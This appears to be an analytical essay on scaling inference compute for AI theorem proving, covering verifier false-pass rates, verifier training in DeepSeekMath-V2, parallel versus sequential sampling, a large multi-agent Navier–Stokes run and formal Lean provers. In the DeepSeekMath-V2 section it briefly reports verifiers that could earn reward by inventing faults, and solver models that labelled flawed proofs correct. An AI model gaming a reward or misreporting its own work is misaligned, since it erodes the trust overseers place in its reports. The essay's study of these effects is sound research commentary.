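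In the first version of the experiment, the prompt included hints to try induction on problem 1 and coordinate geometry on problem 2. Huang and Yang later removed both hints, changed nothing else, and still got proofs of both problems from Gemini, though with more compute. They conclude that the hints only narrowed the search. That seems right, but without a figure for the extra compute, it's hard to say how much the hints reduced the searching.

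All three models failed problem 6, the grid problem. The published Gemini attempt gives 4,048, the answer for holes placed along a diagonal, and relies on the claim that every tile lies entirely to the left of the holes or entirely to the right. The central square of the 4×4 pinwheel is a counterexample, because it lies to the left of the hole in the second row and to the right of the hole in the third.

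The pipeline and the baseline also didn't use equal compute. If MathArena's drafts had the same token limit, 32 of them would total about 1 million tokens, while a single pipeline run can use twice that, and the program can make many runs. Some of the gain may come from extra thinking that any method could have used, especially since one request didn't allow enough tokens for a typical olympiad problem.

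### Why the false-pass rate sets a ceiling

Generating more drafts makes it more likely that at least one contains a correct proof, but doesn't help identify it. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, made this point about computer programs checked against an incomplete set of tests. Some wrong programs pass, and resampling doesn't lower the chance that a given wrong program will pass. Passing programs from weaker models were also wrong more often, so some of these models couldn't match a single try by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

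Suppose that a draft is correct with probability p, and that the verifier passes correct proofs at rate t and wrong ones at rate f. Out of all drafts, a fraction pt are correct and pass, and a fraction (1 − p)f are wrong and pass. The share of accepted proofs that are correct is therefore

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

With p = 10%, t = 80% and f = 10%, this is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or 47%. If f falls to 1%, it becomes 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.009), or 90%.

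Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, calls this share the precision ceiling and proves how fast a system approaches it. If s is the chance that a draft passes, right or wrong, then N independent drafts produce a correct submission with probability equal to the ceiling times 1 − (1 − s)^N. The same example gives:

| Drafts | f = 10% | f = 1% | f = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
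| 10 | 39.8% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
| 100 | 47.1% | 89.9% | 100.0% |
| 1,000 | 47.1% | 89.9% | 100.0% |

All three columns use the same model, although the first looks like the results of a model that has reached its limit. The last column is roughly the situation in Lean. So we can't tell from a refinement pipeline's flat curve whether the solver or the verifier has reached its limit.

The ceiling also drops as problems get harder. If p is 1% instead of 10%, a verifier with f = 1% gives a ceiling of only 45%. To keep the ceiling the same, f has to fall roughly in proportion to p. This is a serious problem for long runs, which people mostly use on problems where p is small.

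Checking can help produce a correct proof as well as pick one out, because the verifier's list of faults can improve the next draft. This would raise p, an effect the table leaves out. If corrections raised p from 10% to 30%, the ceiling at f = 10% would rise from 47% to 77% without any improvement in the verifier.

### Training a verifier

Huang and Yang used one model as both solver and verifier, with a different prompt for each role. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model specifically to check proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of machine-written proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (sound apart from minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). In reinforcement learning, the verifier's reward was 1 minus the gap between its score and the mathematicians' score.

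A verifier can earn that reward by correctly giving a bad proof 0 while inventing the fault, which doesn't help a solver repair the proof. The team therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the faults in a report exist and justify the score. Adding its judgment to the reward raised the reports' average quality rating from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the scores less accurate. The meta-verifier also supplied those ratings, so the gain may partly reflect the verifier learning to write reports that the meta-verifier rates highly.

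The team then used the verifier to train a proof-writing model. The reward weighted proof quality at 0.76 and honest self-assessment at 0.24. Without this training, the model tended to label its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found errors.

A better solver makes a verifier's job harder. On three coding tests, Iyengar found that wrong answers passed the checks more often when they came from more capable models. Shao and colleagues dealt with this by retraining the verifier on new, automatically labelled proofs. They ran many checks on each proof, had the meta-verifier confirm any reported faults, and gave a 1 to proofs with no confirmed fault. This process replaced human labelling entirely in the last two training rounds. In spot checks, the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement, but if every check misses a proof's faults, that proof will enter the training data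 labelled as correct.

On 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 IMO, the team let the finished model revise each proof up to seven times. Average scores rose substantially as they allowed more revisions. For the hardest contests they used a much larger search:

- The search starts with 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times, for 4,096 checks.
- It pairs each of the 64 best proofs with eight of its reports, and the model writes a new proof from every pair, for 512 rewrites per round.
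- It stops when a proof passes all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds.

With this search, DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six 2025 olympiad problems and scored 73.8% on the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam it scored 118 of 120, compared with 90 for the best human contestant. Experts marked the proofs. These scores come from one very large budget, so they don't show how well the model would have done with a tenth of the checking.

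The fully solved problems had proofs that passed all 64 checks. To have even a 50% chance of doing so, a proof must pass each check about 98.9% of the time, so the verifier was very consistent on those proofs. This is evidence that t is high, but it provides little information about f.

### Pipelines in 2026

Small models benefit from the loop too. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* applied Huang and Yang's method to SU-01, a model with 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active. The paper reports these scores:

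| Test | One draft | With the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 IMO | 21 of 42 | 35 of 42 |
| 2026 USA olympiad | 15 of 42 | 35 of 42 |
| 30 basic proof problems | 77.1% | 91.0% |
| 30 advanced proof problems | 38.1% | 49.5% |

On the USA olympiad, 35 was also the highest score among 340 human contestants. A program graded the single drafts on the two olympiads, while people graded the refined proofs, so some of the gain there may come from the difference in grading. A typical check took 28,700 tokens, about a quarter as many as a first draft, so passing five checks in a row takes more tokens than writing the draft.

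*Nemotron-Cascade 2* used the DeepSeekMath-V2 search, and its scores rose steadily over five rounds. It began with 128 drafts per problem and checked each draft 64 times, for a total of 8,192 checks before any rewriting. For easier problems, the team cut this to 32 drafts and 16 checks.

Moshkov and colleagues, Nvidia's 2026 olympiad team, published the most useful data on how gains change with more rounds. They ran their pipeline on 30 problems and added up the scores of accepted proofs after each round, out of a possible 210. A jury of three other companies' models scored the proofs.

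| Round | Released model | Version trained by reinforcement learning | All three versions together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 47 | 91 |
| 2 | 72 | 82 | 160 |
| 4 | 114 | 137 | 167 |
| 8 | 145 | 152 | 167 |

For the released model, successive doublings of the number of rounds added 38, 42 and 31 points, a roughly log-linear gain. The three versions together levelled off after three rounds, but they started with three times as many drafts and so reached a high score sooner. The number of rounds is only a rough measure of compute, because the search stops working on a problem once it accepts a proof.

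The team also measured how often different checking rules pass right and wrong proofs, again using the jury as the standard. The last column below shows the ceiling calculated from those rates with the formula, assuming p is 10%.

| Rule for accepting a proof | Correct proofs passed | Wrong proofs passed | Ceiling at p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model, 8 of 8 checks | 77.2% | 31.6% | 21% |
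| Version trained on worked examples, 8 of 8 | 30.9% | 4.5% | 43% |
| Both specially trained versions, 14 of 16 | 40.6% | 17.0% | 21% |
| Both specially trained versions, 16 of 16 | 18.7% | 1.1% | 65% |

Nvidia used the last rule at the olympiad. It rejects more than four-fifths of correct proofs, so the search needs about four times as many drafts per correct acceptance as it would with the released model's rule. Moshkov and colleagues accept the extra hours of searching in exchange for a lower f, because accepting a wrong proof ends the search, while rejecting a correct one only delays it.

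The 65% figure is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the false-pass rate runs from 0 to 2.7%, which puts the ceiling anywhere from 43% to 100%. The audit also deliberately included many difficult, high-scoring proofs, so its rates may not hold for ordinary drafts. The jury gave full marks to 23 of the 25 proofs the rule accepted, or 92%. This is higher than 65%, probably because rewriting had raised p well above 10%.

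### Tuned prompts and remembered problems

One worry about Huang and Yang's result is that they developed prompts while looking at problems whose solutions were already public. They reply that they had been using the verifier since well before the contest, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 were also released before the contest. GPT-5 was released afterwards, but they argue that any remembered solutions would also have raised its baseline score. I don't find that last argument fully convincing, because a model that partly remembers a solution could make more use of it over 30 rounds of correction than in one draft.

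Their best evidence comes from MathArena, which ran the public code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students. The pipeline scored 94.5%, which would have placed third among 434 contestants, while Gemini alone scored 57.7% and would have placed 92nd. The contest took place after the code's release, so neither memory of the problems nor tuning on them can explain the gain.

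Luong and colleagues got a less flattering result on their 30 advanced proof problems, with human graders. Converted to points, the scores were:

| Problems | Gemini 2.5 Pro | With the pipeline | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 new problems | 20 of 126 | 22 of 126 | 2 |
| 6 altered problems from the 2024 IMO | 3 of 42 | 8 of 42 | 5 |
| 6 problems from the 2025 USA olympiad | 14 of 42 | 22 of 42 | 8 |

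Thirteen of the 15 extra points came from problems based on past contests, and Luong and colleagues suggest overfitting as the reason. A similar pattern could appear if the new problems were harder, because a verifier has little to select when almost no drafts are correct. But Gemini alone did worse on the altered IMO problems than on the new ones, and the pipeline still gained more on the altered ones. That suggests memory explains the pattern better than difficulty does, although five points is less than one full solution.

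Together with the university contest results, this most likely means that repeated checking and rewriting makes a model much more reliable on problems it can nearly solve, but helps much less on new problems far beyond its ability.

### When the verifier shares the solver's mistakes

Huang and Yang say that their verifier seldom misses critical errors, and that running it a few more times would very likely catch any it missed. They base this on experience and did not measure it. In a test by Luong and colleagues, models sorted 1,000 proofs into four grades without seeing a reference solution. The best, OpenAI's o3, chose the right grade 54% of the time. Sorting into four grades is harder than accepting or rejecting, but the result gives little reason to trust a mid-2025 verifier without testing it.

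Repeated checks work well only if their errors are independent. Suppose that 2% of wrong proofs pass every check and the rest pass each check 20% of the time. One check accepts 21.6% of wrong proofs, and requiring five passes cuts this to just over 2%. Requiring fifty passes still leaves 2%, but it also rejects far more correct proofs. A correct proof that passes each check 95% of the time passes all five 77% of the time and all fifty only 8% of the time.

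Majority voting can even make things worse. A wrong proof that the verifier accepts 60% of the time will almost always win a large vote, but it passes five checks in a row only 8% of the time. Iyengar proves that voting lowers the ceiling whenever it raises the pass rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than the pass rate of correct ones. Real model judges met this condition on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but not on a set of graduate-level science questions. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges.

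In Nvidia's audit, the jury gave one accepted proof a zero because it relied on an invalid rearrangement of columns, the same kind of mistake SU-01 made on the grid problem. Each of the three versions of Nvidia's model had given the proof full marks in all eight of its checks, so even a rule requiring all 24 checks to agree would have accepted it.

A differently trained verifier can catch errors that the first one misses. The version trained on worked examples wrongly passed eight proofs in the audit, and the version trained by reinforcement learning rejected six of them. But models trained by different companies can still miss the same errors. On problems 3 and 6 of the 2026 olympiad, the outside jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 overrated Nvidia's work by about two points in total, and so did Nvidia's own verifier.

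## One long chain, many parallel attempts, or a fresh start

A refinement pipeline combines parallel drafts with repeated corrections. Other arrangements divide the same compute differently, which affects how long a run takes, which results its parts can share, and which mistakes remain at the end.

### What limits each arrangement

In one continuous chain, the model can use everything it has written so far, until the text fills its context window. At 50 tokens a second, filling a window of a million tokens takes about five and a half hours. An unbroken chain lasting several days would need a window of many millions of tokens. Early mistakes also stay in the context and can influence later reasoning.

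A mistake in one independent attempt doesn't carry over to the others, and eight one-hour attempts on separate chips finish in an hour. But no attempt can use a lemma proved in another, and a judge that accepts wrong proofs limits the success rate.

Threads that exchange findings can all use a lemma as soon as one of them has it, but a false lemma can spread just as easily, and reading messages takes compute. If every thread sends one message to every other, ten threads have 90 messages to read and 10,000 threads have nearly 100 million, so a large group has to limit which messages are exchanged. Communication can also catch errors. The prompt for the cycle double cover proof asked for up to 64 agents, and Scientific American's report on the proof describes combining many communicating AIs as a known way to reduce false proofs and invented references.

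The fourth arrangement is to have the model summarise its progress, clear its context and start again from the notes. This removes the limit on total length but loses detail. If each summary has a 95% chance of keeping a fact the proof will need, that fact has only a 36% chance of surviving 20 restarts. A summary can also keep a false claim but drop the working that would have exposed it. Whether restarting helps also depends on the model. Hasan and colleagues found that fresh starts doubled Muse's success rate but made no difference to Opus's.

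### Why successive answers trailed independent ones

*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compared independent attempts (parallel sampling) with a series of answers in which the model saw either its latest answer or all its earlier ones (sequential sampling). In principle, a series can do anything that independent attempts can, because the model can ignore its earlier answers.

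For mathematics, the team tested Qwen3 models, small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. The team ran each series for eight rounds and repeated it eight times. For the parallel method, the team drew 64 answers per problem and took majority votes among random subsets.

Parallel sampling did better than having the model answer repeatedly in series, especially with the Qwen and DeepSeek models. The series did slightly better when the model saw only its latest answer. Prompting it with only "Please re-answer" also worked better than asking it to find and fix its own faults, which sometimes lowered the Qwen models' accuracy. Parallel sampling also did better on 167 programming problems, where the team picked the program that passed the most tests.

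Gu and colleagues tested three explanations. One was that parallel sampling does better because a vote picks its final answer. But when they applied the same vote to the answers in a series, accuracy became steadier without improving. Even assuming a perfect judge, which picks a correct answer whenever there is one, parallel sampling's lead remained or grew. So the series must have contained a correct answer less often than the parallel samples. On the programming problems, where some series had replaced a correct program with a wrong one, better selection narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

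Another explanation was that earlier answers make the input too long. To test this, the team put unrelated computer code in front of the programming problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 62.2% of them without the added code and 63.2% with about 32,000 tokens of it. The best of eight attempts succeeded 77.8% of the time in both cases. This is good evidence that length alone does little harm at this scale, but a wrong solution to the same problem may be harder to ignore than unrelated code.

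The team's preferred explanation is that a model explores less once its own earlier answers are in its context. When all of them were included, Gemini's thinking shrank to under 2,000 tokens on average, which the team calls "laziness". In one series, Qwen3-14B answered 147 twice in a row, with almost the same faulty argument, when the correct answer was 735.

The team also measured how similar the solutions were, using software that turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists. The maximum similarity score is 1.

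| Model and task | Independent attempts | Seeing the latest answer | Seeing all earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, mathematics | 0.921 | 0.950 | 0.962 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, mathematics | 0.916 | 0.946 | 0.945 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, programming | 0.877 | 0.963 | 0.966 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, programming | 0.839 | 0.902 | 0.904 |

Independent solutions were less alike for every model, and a second measuring tool gave the same result. The team also found induction heads in Qwen3-14B, which are components that continue patterns from earlier text. They were active whether the earlier answers were right or wrong. This makes copying a plausible mechanism, but it doesn't establish how much of the gap it causes.

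Copying earlier answers could greatly reduce a model's chance of finding a right one. If a fresh attempt is right 20% of the time, eight independent attempts include a right answer 83% of the time. That falls to 40% if the model works in eight successive rounds, copying its previous answer in 80% of the rounds after the first and making a fresh attempt in the others.

The comparison matches the two methods by number of answers rather than by tokens. A model that thinks less in later rounds uses less compute, so some of the gap may come from less total thinking. Each round also starts from a finished answer, with the earlier thinking deleted or summarised, so the experiment is better evidence about restarts and correction loops than about one unbroken chain. The work was finished by September 2025, and newer models may copy their own earlier work less.

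### Results that favour depth

In the same study, better feedback closed most of the gap between sequential attempts and parallel sampling. Gu and colleagues showed the models their errors on the hidden tests that a program must pass to count as correct. With this feedback, sequential attempts caught up with parallel sampling for Gemini 2.5 Flash and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, but not for a 7-billion-parameter one. On the hardest problems, parallel sampling still did as well or better.

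A model wouldn't normally see hidden tests, and Gu and colleagues note that feedback this good on mathematics might need a stronger model or a person. Lean supplies part of it by identifying the step that fails, although it can't show that the whole strategy is hopeless. Lean's feedback may be why, in Moalla and colleagues' runs with it, one long attempt reached a given success rate with less compute than three separate ones.

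Longer attempts also helped Claude Opus 4.8 on olympiad proofs, where it needed time to carry out a strategy after finding it. In theory, a single long chain can be necessary when each step depends on the one before. The evidence therefore favours parallel attempts when the difficulty is finding an idea, and longer attempts when the model has an idea and reliable feedback on its progress.

Famous single-model results are harder to use as evidence for the value of one long chain. OpenAI says its unit distance proof came from a general-purpose model, with no added program to search through proof strategies. That rules out one kind of external search, but the model could still have run several chains internally. The Decoder mentions hints that OpenAI's 2025 olympiad model was a multi-agent system, so its hours of reasoning may not have been one chain.

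Google DeepMind's Deep Think makes parallel attempts within a single response, a method the company calls "parallel thinking". Gu and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, describe it as generating several independent lines of thinking and then one solution. Combining the lines can achieve more than voting between them, because the final proof might use a lemma from one line and a case analysis from another. If the lines are independent, though, none can build on another's lemma until the end.

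### The Navier–Stokes run

The largest documented run used all four arrangements. OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August 2026. On 1 September it heard rumours that someone had resolved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million prize. It then set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few other important ones. Agents could message only others in their own group.

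For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that a smooth flow always stays smooth, while others tried to disprove it. OpenAI also included easier questions, including whether the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction), can break down with no outside force. Nearly 100 agents worked on the Euler question for about 50 hours and proved that they can, which surprised OpenAI.

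OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and put the Euler solution in their prompts. It encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later it used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful findings from each group, and wrote follow-up prompts based on them. Partway through, it also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model.

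*Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* (OpenAI, 2026) proves that, for every positive viscosity, a smooth outside force can drive a fluid from rest to unbounded speed in finite time while the fluid's energy stays bounded. A group of about 10,000 agents had the proof 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to check it in Lean.

Keeping the groups apart at first and merging their findings later is a sensible response to the copying problem, since no group could settle on another's early idea. Within groups, the agents sent 2.7 million messages, about one for every 48,000 output tokens. At 50 tokens a second, an agent would write for roughly 16 minutes per message, so the agents did most of their work separately. They also can't all have read every message. If messages averaged 200 tokens, they would total 540 million tokens, about 40 times what an average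 agent wrote.

People chose the problems, assigned the versions, added the easier questions, moved the agents after the Euler result and decided when to merge findings. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* quotes OpenAI's Dan Roberts, who compared the researchers to a bumblebee "cross-pollinating across different groups". The group that found the proof had received this guidance, so the result doesn't show what 10,000 agents would have done with only the problem statement.

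### How much of the 88 hours had to be serial

Serial work is work that has to happen in order, because each step needs the result of the one before. In a simple model, a run with n agents takes

T = S + P/n

hours, where S is the serial part and P is the number of agent-hours that the agents can share out. The Euler run gives one equation, 50 = S + P/100. If S is zero, P is 5,000, and 1,000 agents would have finished in five hours. If S is 40 hours, P is 1,000, and 1,000 agents would have needed 41 hours. Both fit the published figures equally well, and finding out which is closer would take another run with a different number of agents. Even then, luck could change the time, since the model ignores the chance of finding the right idea early.

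The Navier–Stokes run doesn't supply that second equation, because the problem was different and harder. The run also had two stages, and the prompts for the second drew on the Euler proof from the first, but the second stage may not have depended on that proof mathematically. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said the company's Euler proof used totally different means from those of two outside mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge. The Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to theirs. The Euler result may have mattered mainly because it led OpenAI to concentrate its computing on Navier–Stokes.

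### The dispute over credit

Buckmaster, of New York University, and Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had announced the night before OpenAI's announcement that they had proved the Euler equations can break down under a smooth outside force. They had help from several companies' models, including OpenAI's. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and then adopted their method for the full problem. Axios reports that he also asked whether his and Alpöge's private work in Codex could have played a role, and alleged that Bubeck had pushed to remove Alpöge from authorship because Alpöge worked for a competitor.

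OpenAI denied using the pair's work. It agreed that the rumours had prompted its effort, but said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the work before the pair published it. "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models," Bubeck told reporters. On the day of the announcement, the company said it was unlikely, but not impossible, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. It recognised their priority on the Euler equations with an outside force, noted that its own Euler result was for the case without one, and said it wouldn't claim the prize.

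Both teams drew on the same published research, so the similarity between their methods isn't strong evidence of copying. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who by 2023 had made a version of the Euler equations break down by combining infinitely many well-behaved layers of flow. The outside force they used wasn't smooth enough to meet the prize's conditions, a problem both AI-assisted efforts appear to have solved. OpenAI's agents could have found the approach in the stored copy of the internet they were able to search, though other sources may also have influenced the model.

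Martínez-Zoroa developed the non-computer methods behind the approach in a 2021 dissertation, so the agents' 88 hours cover the last part of a line of work that people had pursued for years.

### One agent and one prompt

A month later, according to Slashdot, OpenAI reported that almost all of its October results had, by contrast, come from one agent and one prompt. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, says "most" rather than "almost all". If Leech and colleagues are right that a typical October result took 1 to 20 million tokens, the Navier–Stokes run used between 6,500 and 130,000 times as many. At 1 to 20 million tokens each, all of the roughly 4,000 attempts together would have used 4 to 80 billion tokens, less than the Navier–Stokes run alone.

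Many open problems therefore don't need many agents working in parallel. We can learn much less about serial time from the October results, because their "three hours" measures compute, not the length of a chain. OpenAI also published its prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders can only partly check the one-prompt description.

A short run can also depend on other runs. One October paper addresses Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, the question of whether an algorithm can always tell if a polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues note that its 62-page proof relies on two other new results from the same release. If the agent received those results in its prompt, the full chain of reasoning behind the proof was longer than the run that finished it.

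## Formal proof search over days

A verifier that sometimes accepts wrong proofs limits what extra hours can achieve, no matter how a developer arranges the attempts. Formal provers mostly avoid this problem because software checks every step of their proofs, so they show most clearly what days of searching can add.

### How a Lean search uses time

A formal prover starts from a theorem written in Lean, for example that n² + n is even for every whole number n. Lean displays the goal and the facts available for proving it. The prover proposes a tactic, a short command that might, for example, split the problem into the cases of even n and odd n. If the tactic is invalid, Lean returns an error and leaves the goal unchanged. If it is valid, Lean replaces the goal with whatever remains to prove, in this case two smaller goals. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

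Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe how AlphaProof automates this. A network with 3 billion parameters looks at a position (the current goals and facts), suggests six tactics, and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. A search program tries the tactics in Lean and builds a tree of the positions they lead to. At each position, it follows the tactic with the highest value of

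Q + c × P × √N / (n + 1)

Q is high when the tactic seems to lead to a short proof. It is 1 if one step remains and about 0.37 if 100 remain. P is the network's initial rating of the tactic. N is how often the search has tried any tactic from this position, and n is how often it has tried this one. The weight c rises slowly with N. A tactic's second term keeps growing while the search tries others, so a long search eventually returns to tactics that looked poor at first.

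New suggestions arrive much more slowly. The program requests another six tactics from the network at a position only when 0.01 × N^0.6, where N is the number of visits to that position, reaches the number of requests already made there. The second request comes after about 2,150 visits and the eleventh after 100,000, so about 46 times as many visits bring only five or six times as many suggestions.

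### Practising on variations of the problem

When searching isn't enough, AlphaProof trains on the problem itself, a method called test-time reinforcement learning:

1. A Gemini model writes variations of the target problem, including simpler cases, generalisations and possible lemmas. Variations that resemble the target serve as seeds for more, which produces hundreds of thousands of them.
2. A copy of AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove the variations and the target, and learns from every proof that Lean accepts.
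3. Training on the target stops once the copy has proved it.

The geometric baseline assumes that every block of compute has the same chance of success. Practice could raise AlphaProof's chance from one block to the next, so it might do better over several days than the baseline would predict from its first few hours.

Rute and Josephson (2024) discussed the method in a Lean community chat days after its announcement. Rute thought that training would be much more efficient than the existing approaches once a single problem was taking hours or days, because separate searches could share what they found. He hoped the technical paper would test this. The paper's main results don't settle it, because they stop plain search at 12 TPU-hours per problem and start practice at 50 TPU-days, a hundred times as much compute. (A TPU is Google's AI chip, and a TPU-day is one chip running for a day.)

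### The 2024 olympiad

Google DeepMind froze AlphaProof's general training and settings before the July 2024 olympiad, then ran it on that year's problems alongside AlphaGeometry 2, a separate program for geometry. Together they scored 28 points, one short of gold.

| Problem | Field | System | Time to solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | AlphaProof | 2–3 days |
| 2 | Number theory | AlphaProof | 2–3 days |
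| 3 | Combinatorics | AlphaProof | Not solved |
| 4 | Geometry | AlphaGeometry 2 | 19 seconds |
| 5 | Combinatorics | AlphaProof | Not solved |
| 6 | Algebra | AlphaProof | 2–3 days |

Google DeepMind announced that its systems solved one problem "within minutes", which must be the geometry problem, since all three of AlphaProof's proofs took days. AlphaGeometry 2's 19-second solving time began when it received a translated version of the problem. Experts translated all the problems by hand and failed to state problem 5 in Lean on the first day. In a side experiment, an automatic translator correctly stated problems 1, 2 and 6, the three that AlphaProof went on to solve.

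Four of the problems asked for an answer as well as a proof. Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed 500 candidate answers for each, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each candidate. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to problem 1 and 98% of those to problem 2, but only 7% of those to problem 6. Problem 6 was the hardest in the contest, and only five students solved it.

According to Scientific American's *AI Reaches Silver-Medal Level at This Year’s Math Olympiad* (2024), AlphaProof needed more than 60 hours for some problems, while students had nine hours for all six. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, one of the two judges, wrote that with that much time per problem, students "would undoubtedly have scored higher". He also expected the computing times to come down.

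*Seed-Prover 1.5* (Jiangjie Chen, Wenxiang Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a ByteDance prover solved five of the six 2025 olympiad problems. The geometry problem took about 36 seconds, and the other four took between 1 and 16.5 hours each.

### AlphaProof's success rate against compute

Hubert and colleagues also tested AlphaProof on 258 past non-geometry olympiad problems and 189 past Putnam problems. The combinatorics column covers 77 of the olympiad problems.

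| Average compute per problem | Method | Olympiad | Olympiad combinatorics | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | Search | 33.2% | 11.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours | Search | 43.7% | 13.5% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days | Practice | 53.9% | 17.6% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days | Practice | 58.3% | 20.3% | 56.1% |

The olympiad score rose by about 4, 5 and 4 points per tenfold increase in compute over the three intervals, a nearly constant rate across a 360,000-fold range. That rate is about a seventh of the 30 points per tenfold increase that Ord found for o1 on the AIME. The Putnam score gained almost 11 points in the last tenfold step, so it showed no sign of levelling off.

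This is good evidence that returns can continue well past the first few hours. However, the line depends on changing methods partway, and plain search might have flattened after 12 TPU-hours. The budgets are also averages over all problems. Practice on each problem stopped once AlphaProof proved it, so unsolved problems received more than the average.

The combinatorics score also rises steadily, but only by 1.6 points per tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, reaching 50% would take about 18 more tenfold increases, which is far beyond any possible budget. The number theory score rose from 38.6% to 75.7% over the same range, according to the figures by subject that Hubert and colleagues published.

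Training also reduced the search that AlphaProof needed. The final version solved about 30% of past olympiad problems with 300 search steps, a rate that earlier versions could not match even with far more search.

### The December 2025 Putnam

The Putnam on 6 December 2025 gave provers twelve new problems. AxiomProver, from the start-up Axiom Math, has the clearest exam-day result. Axiom Math's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that an official proctor passed on the problems after each session began. AxiomProver had solved eight by the end of the exam and solved the other four over the following days.

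The reports on four other provers give times per problem but no exam-day count. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 problems within nine hours. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that its system, which runs Claude Opus 4.5 in a coding program, solved all 12. It also lists times for Harmonic's Aristotle, which solved 10. *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, June 2026) reports that a Google system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro also solved all 12.

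Counting the problems each prover solved within successive time limits gives a rough curve. The AxiomProver column uses the times in Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*.

| Time per problem | Aristotle | Seed-Prover 1.5 | AxiomProver | Numina-Lean-Agent | LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 hour | 6 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 hours | 6 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| 4 hours | 9 | 9 | 7 | 9 | 12 |
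| 8 hours | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| 16 hours | 10 | 11 | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| 34 hours | 10 | 11 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

For the first four systems, most of the solutions came within four hours, and each later doubling of the time added at most three problems. This pattern fits a slowly rising curve and an S-shaped curve approaching the maximum of 12 equally well, and it would also fit a sharp threshold for each problem. Distinguishing these possibilities would take many runs on the same problem at several time limits.

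Results varied in the only test here that was repeated. When Kung and colleagues gave Aristotle two tries per problem, it solved nine problems. It solved B4 but failed B5 and B6, the reverse of its results on those three problems in Liu and colleagues' list. Luck or a change to Aristotle between the tests could explain the difference.

The hours are also a poor measure of compute. Numina-Lean-Agent worked strictly one step at a time, while Seed-Prover 1.5 could use up to 40 chip-days on a problem. Using all 40 within nine hours would take more than 100 chips.

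AxiomProver's listed solving times are hard to reconcile with its exam-day result. It solved eight problems during the exam, including B1 and B5. Axiom Math lists 270 minutes for B1 and 354 for B5, but the afternoon session lasted only 180 minutes. The listed times may be totals for work done in parallel, or they may come from later runs.

### An easy idea that took hours to write down

Problem A5 was the hardest of the twelve for every system in the table. Aristotle failed it in both tests, and Seed-Prover 1.5 also failed it. The other three took longer on it than on any other problem, with Numina-Lean-Agent taking 34 hours.

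The problem concerns patterns of rises and falls in an ordering of the numbers 1 to n. For n = 3, one ordering rises twice (1, 2, 3), while two rise and then fall (1, 3, 2 and 2, 3, 1). The task is to find the most common pattern, and the answer is any pattern that alternates between rises and falls.

Axiom Math's mathematicians and AxiomProver found the same natural idea of cutting the ordering at its largest or smallest number and treating the two pieces separately. People can explain this in a couple of paragraphs, but AxiomProver's Lean proof runs to 2,054 lines and took 518 minutes. In Hasan and colleagues' terms, most of the difficulty was probably execution, at least for AxiomProver. Some of the hours in a formal run therefore go into detail that an ordinary written proof leaves out.

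Numina-Lean-Agent didn't solve A5 with more time alone. It repeatedly got stuck on the key lemma, and Liu and colleagues suspected that the context had become too long. They gave the lemma to a separate agent, which prompted GPT-5.2 for an informal hint and then wrote the Lean proof, repeating this until it succeeded. Adding a tool that drafts proofs in ordinary language had already raised the system's total from 4 problems to 11. These changes to the harness had a larger effect than any doubling of time in the table.

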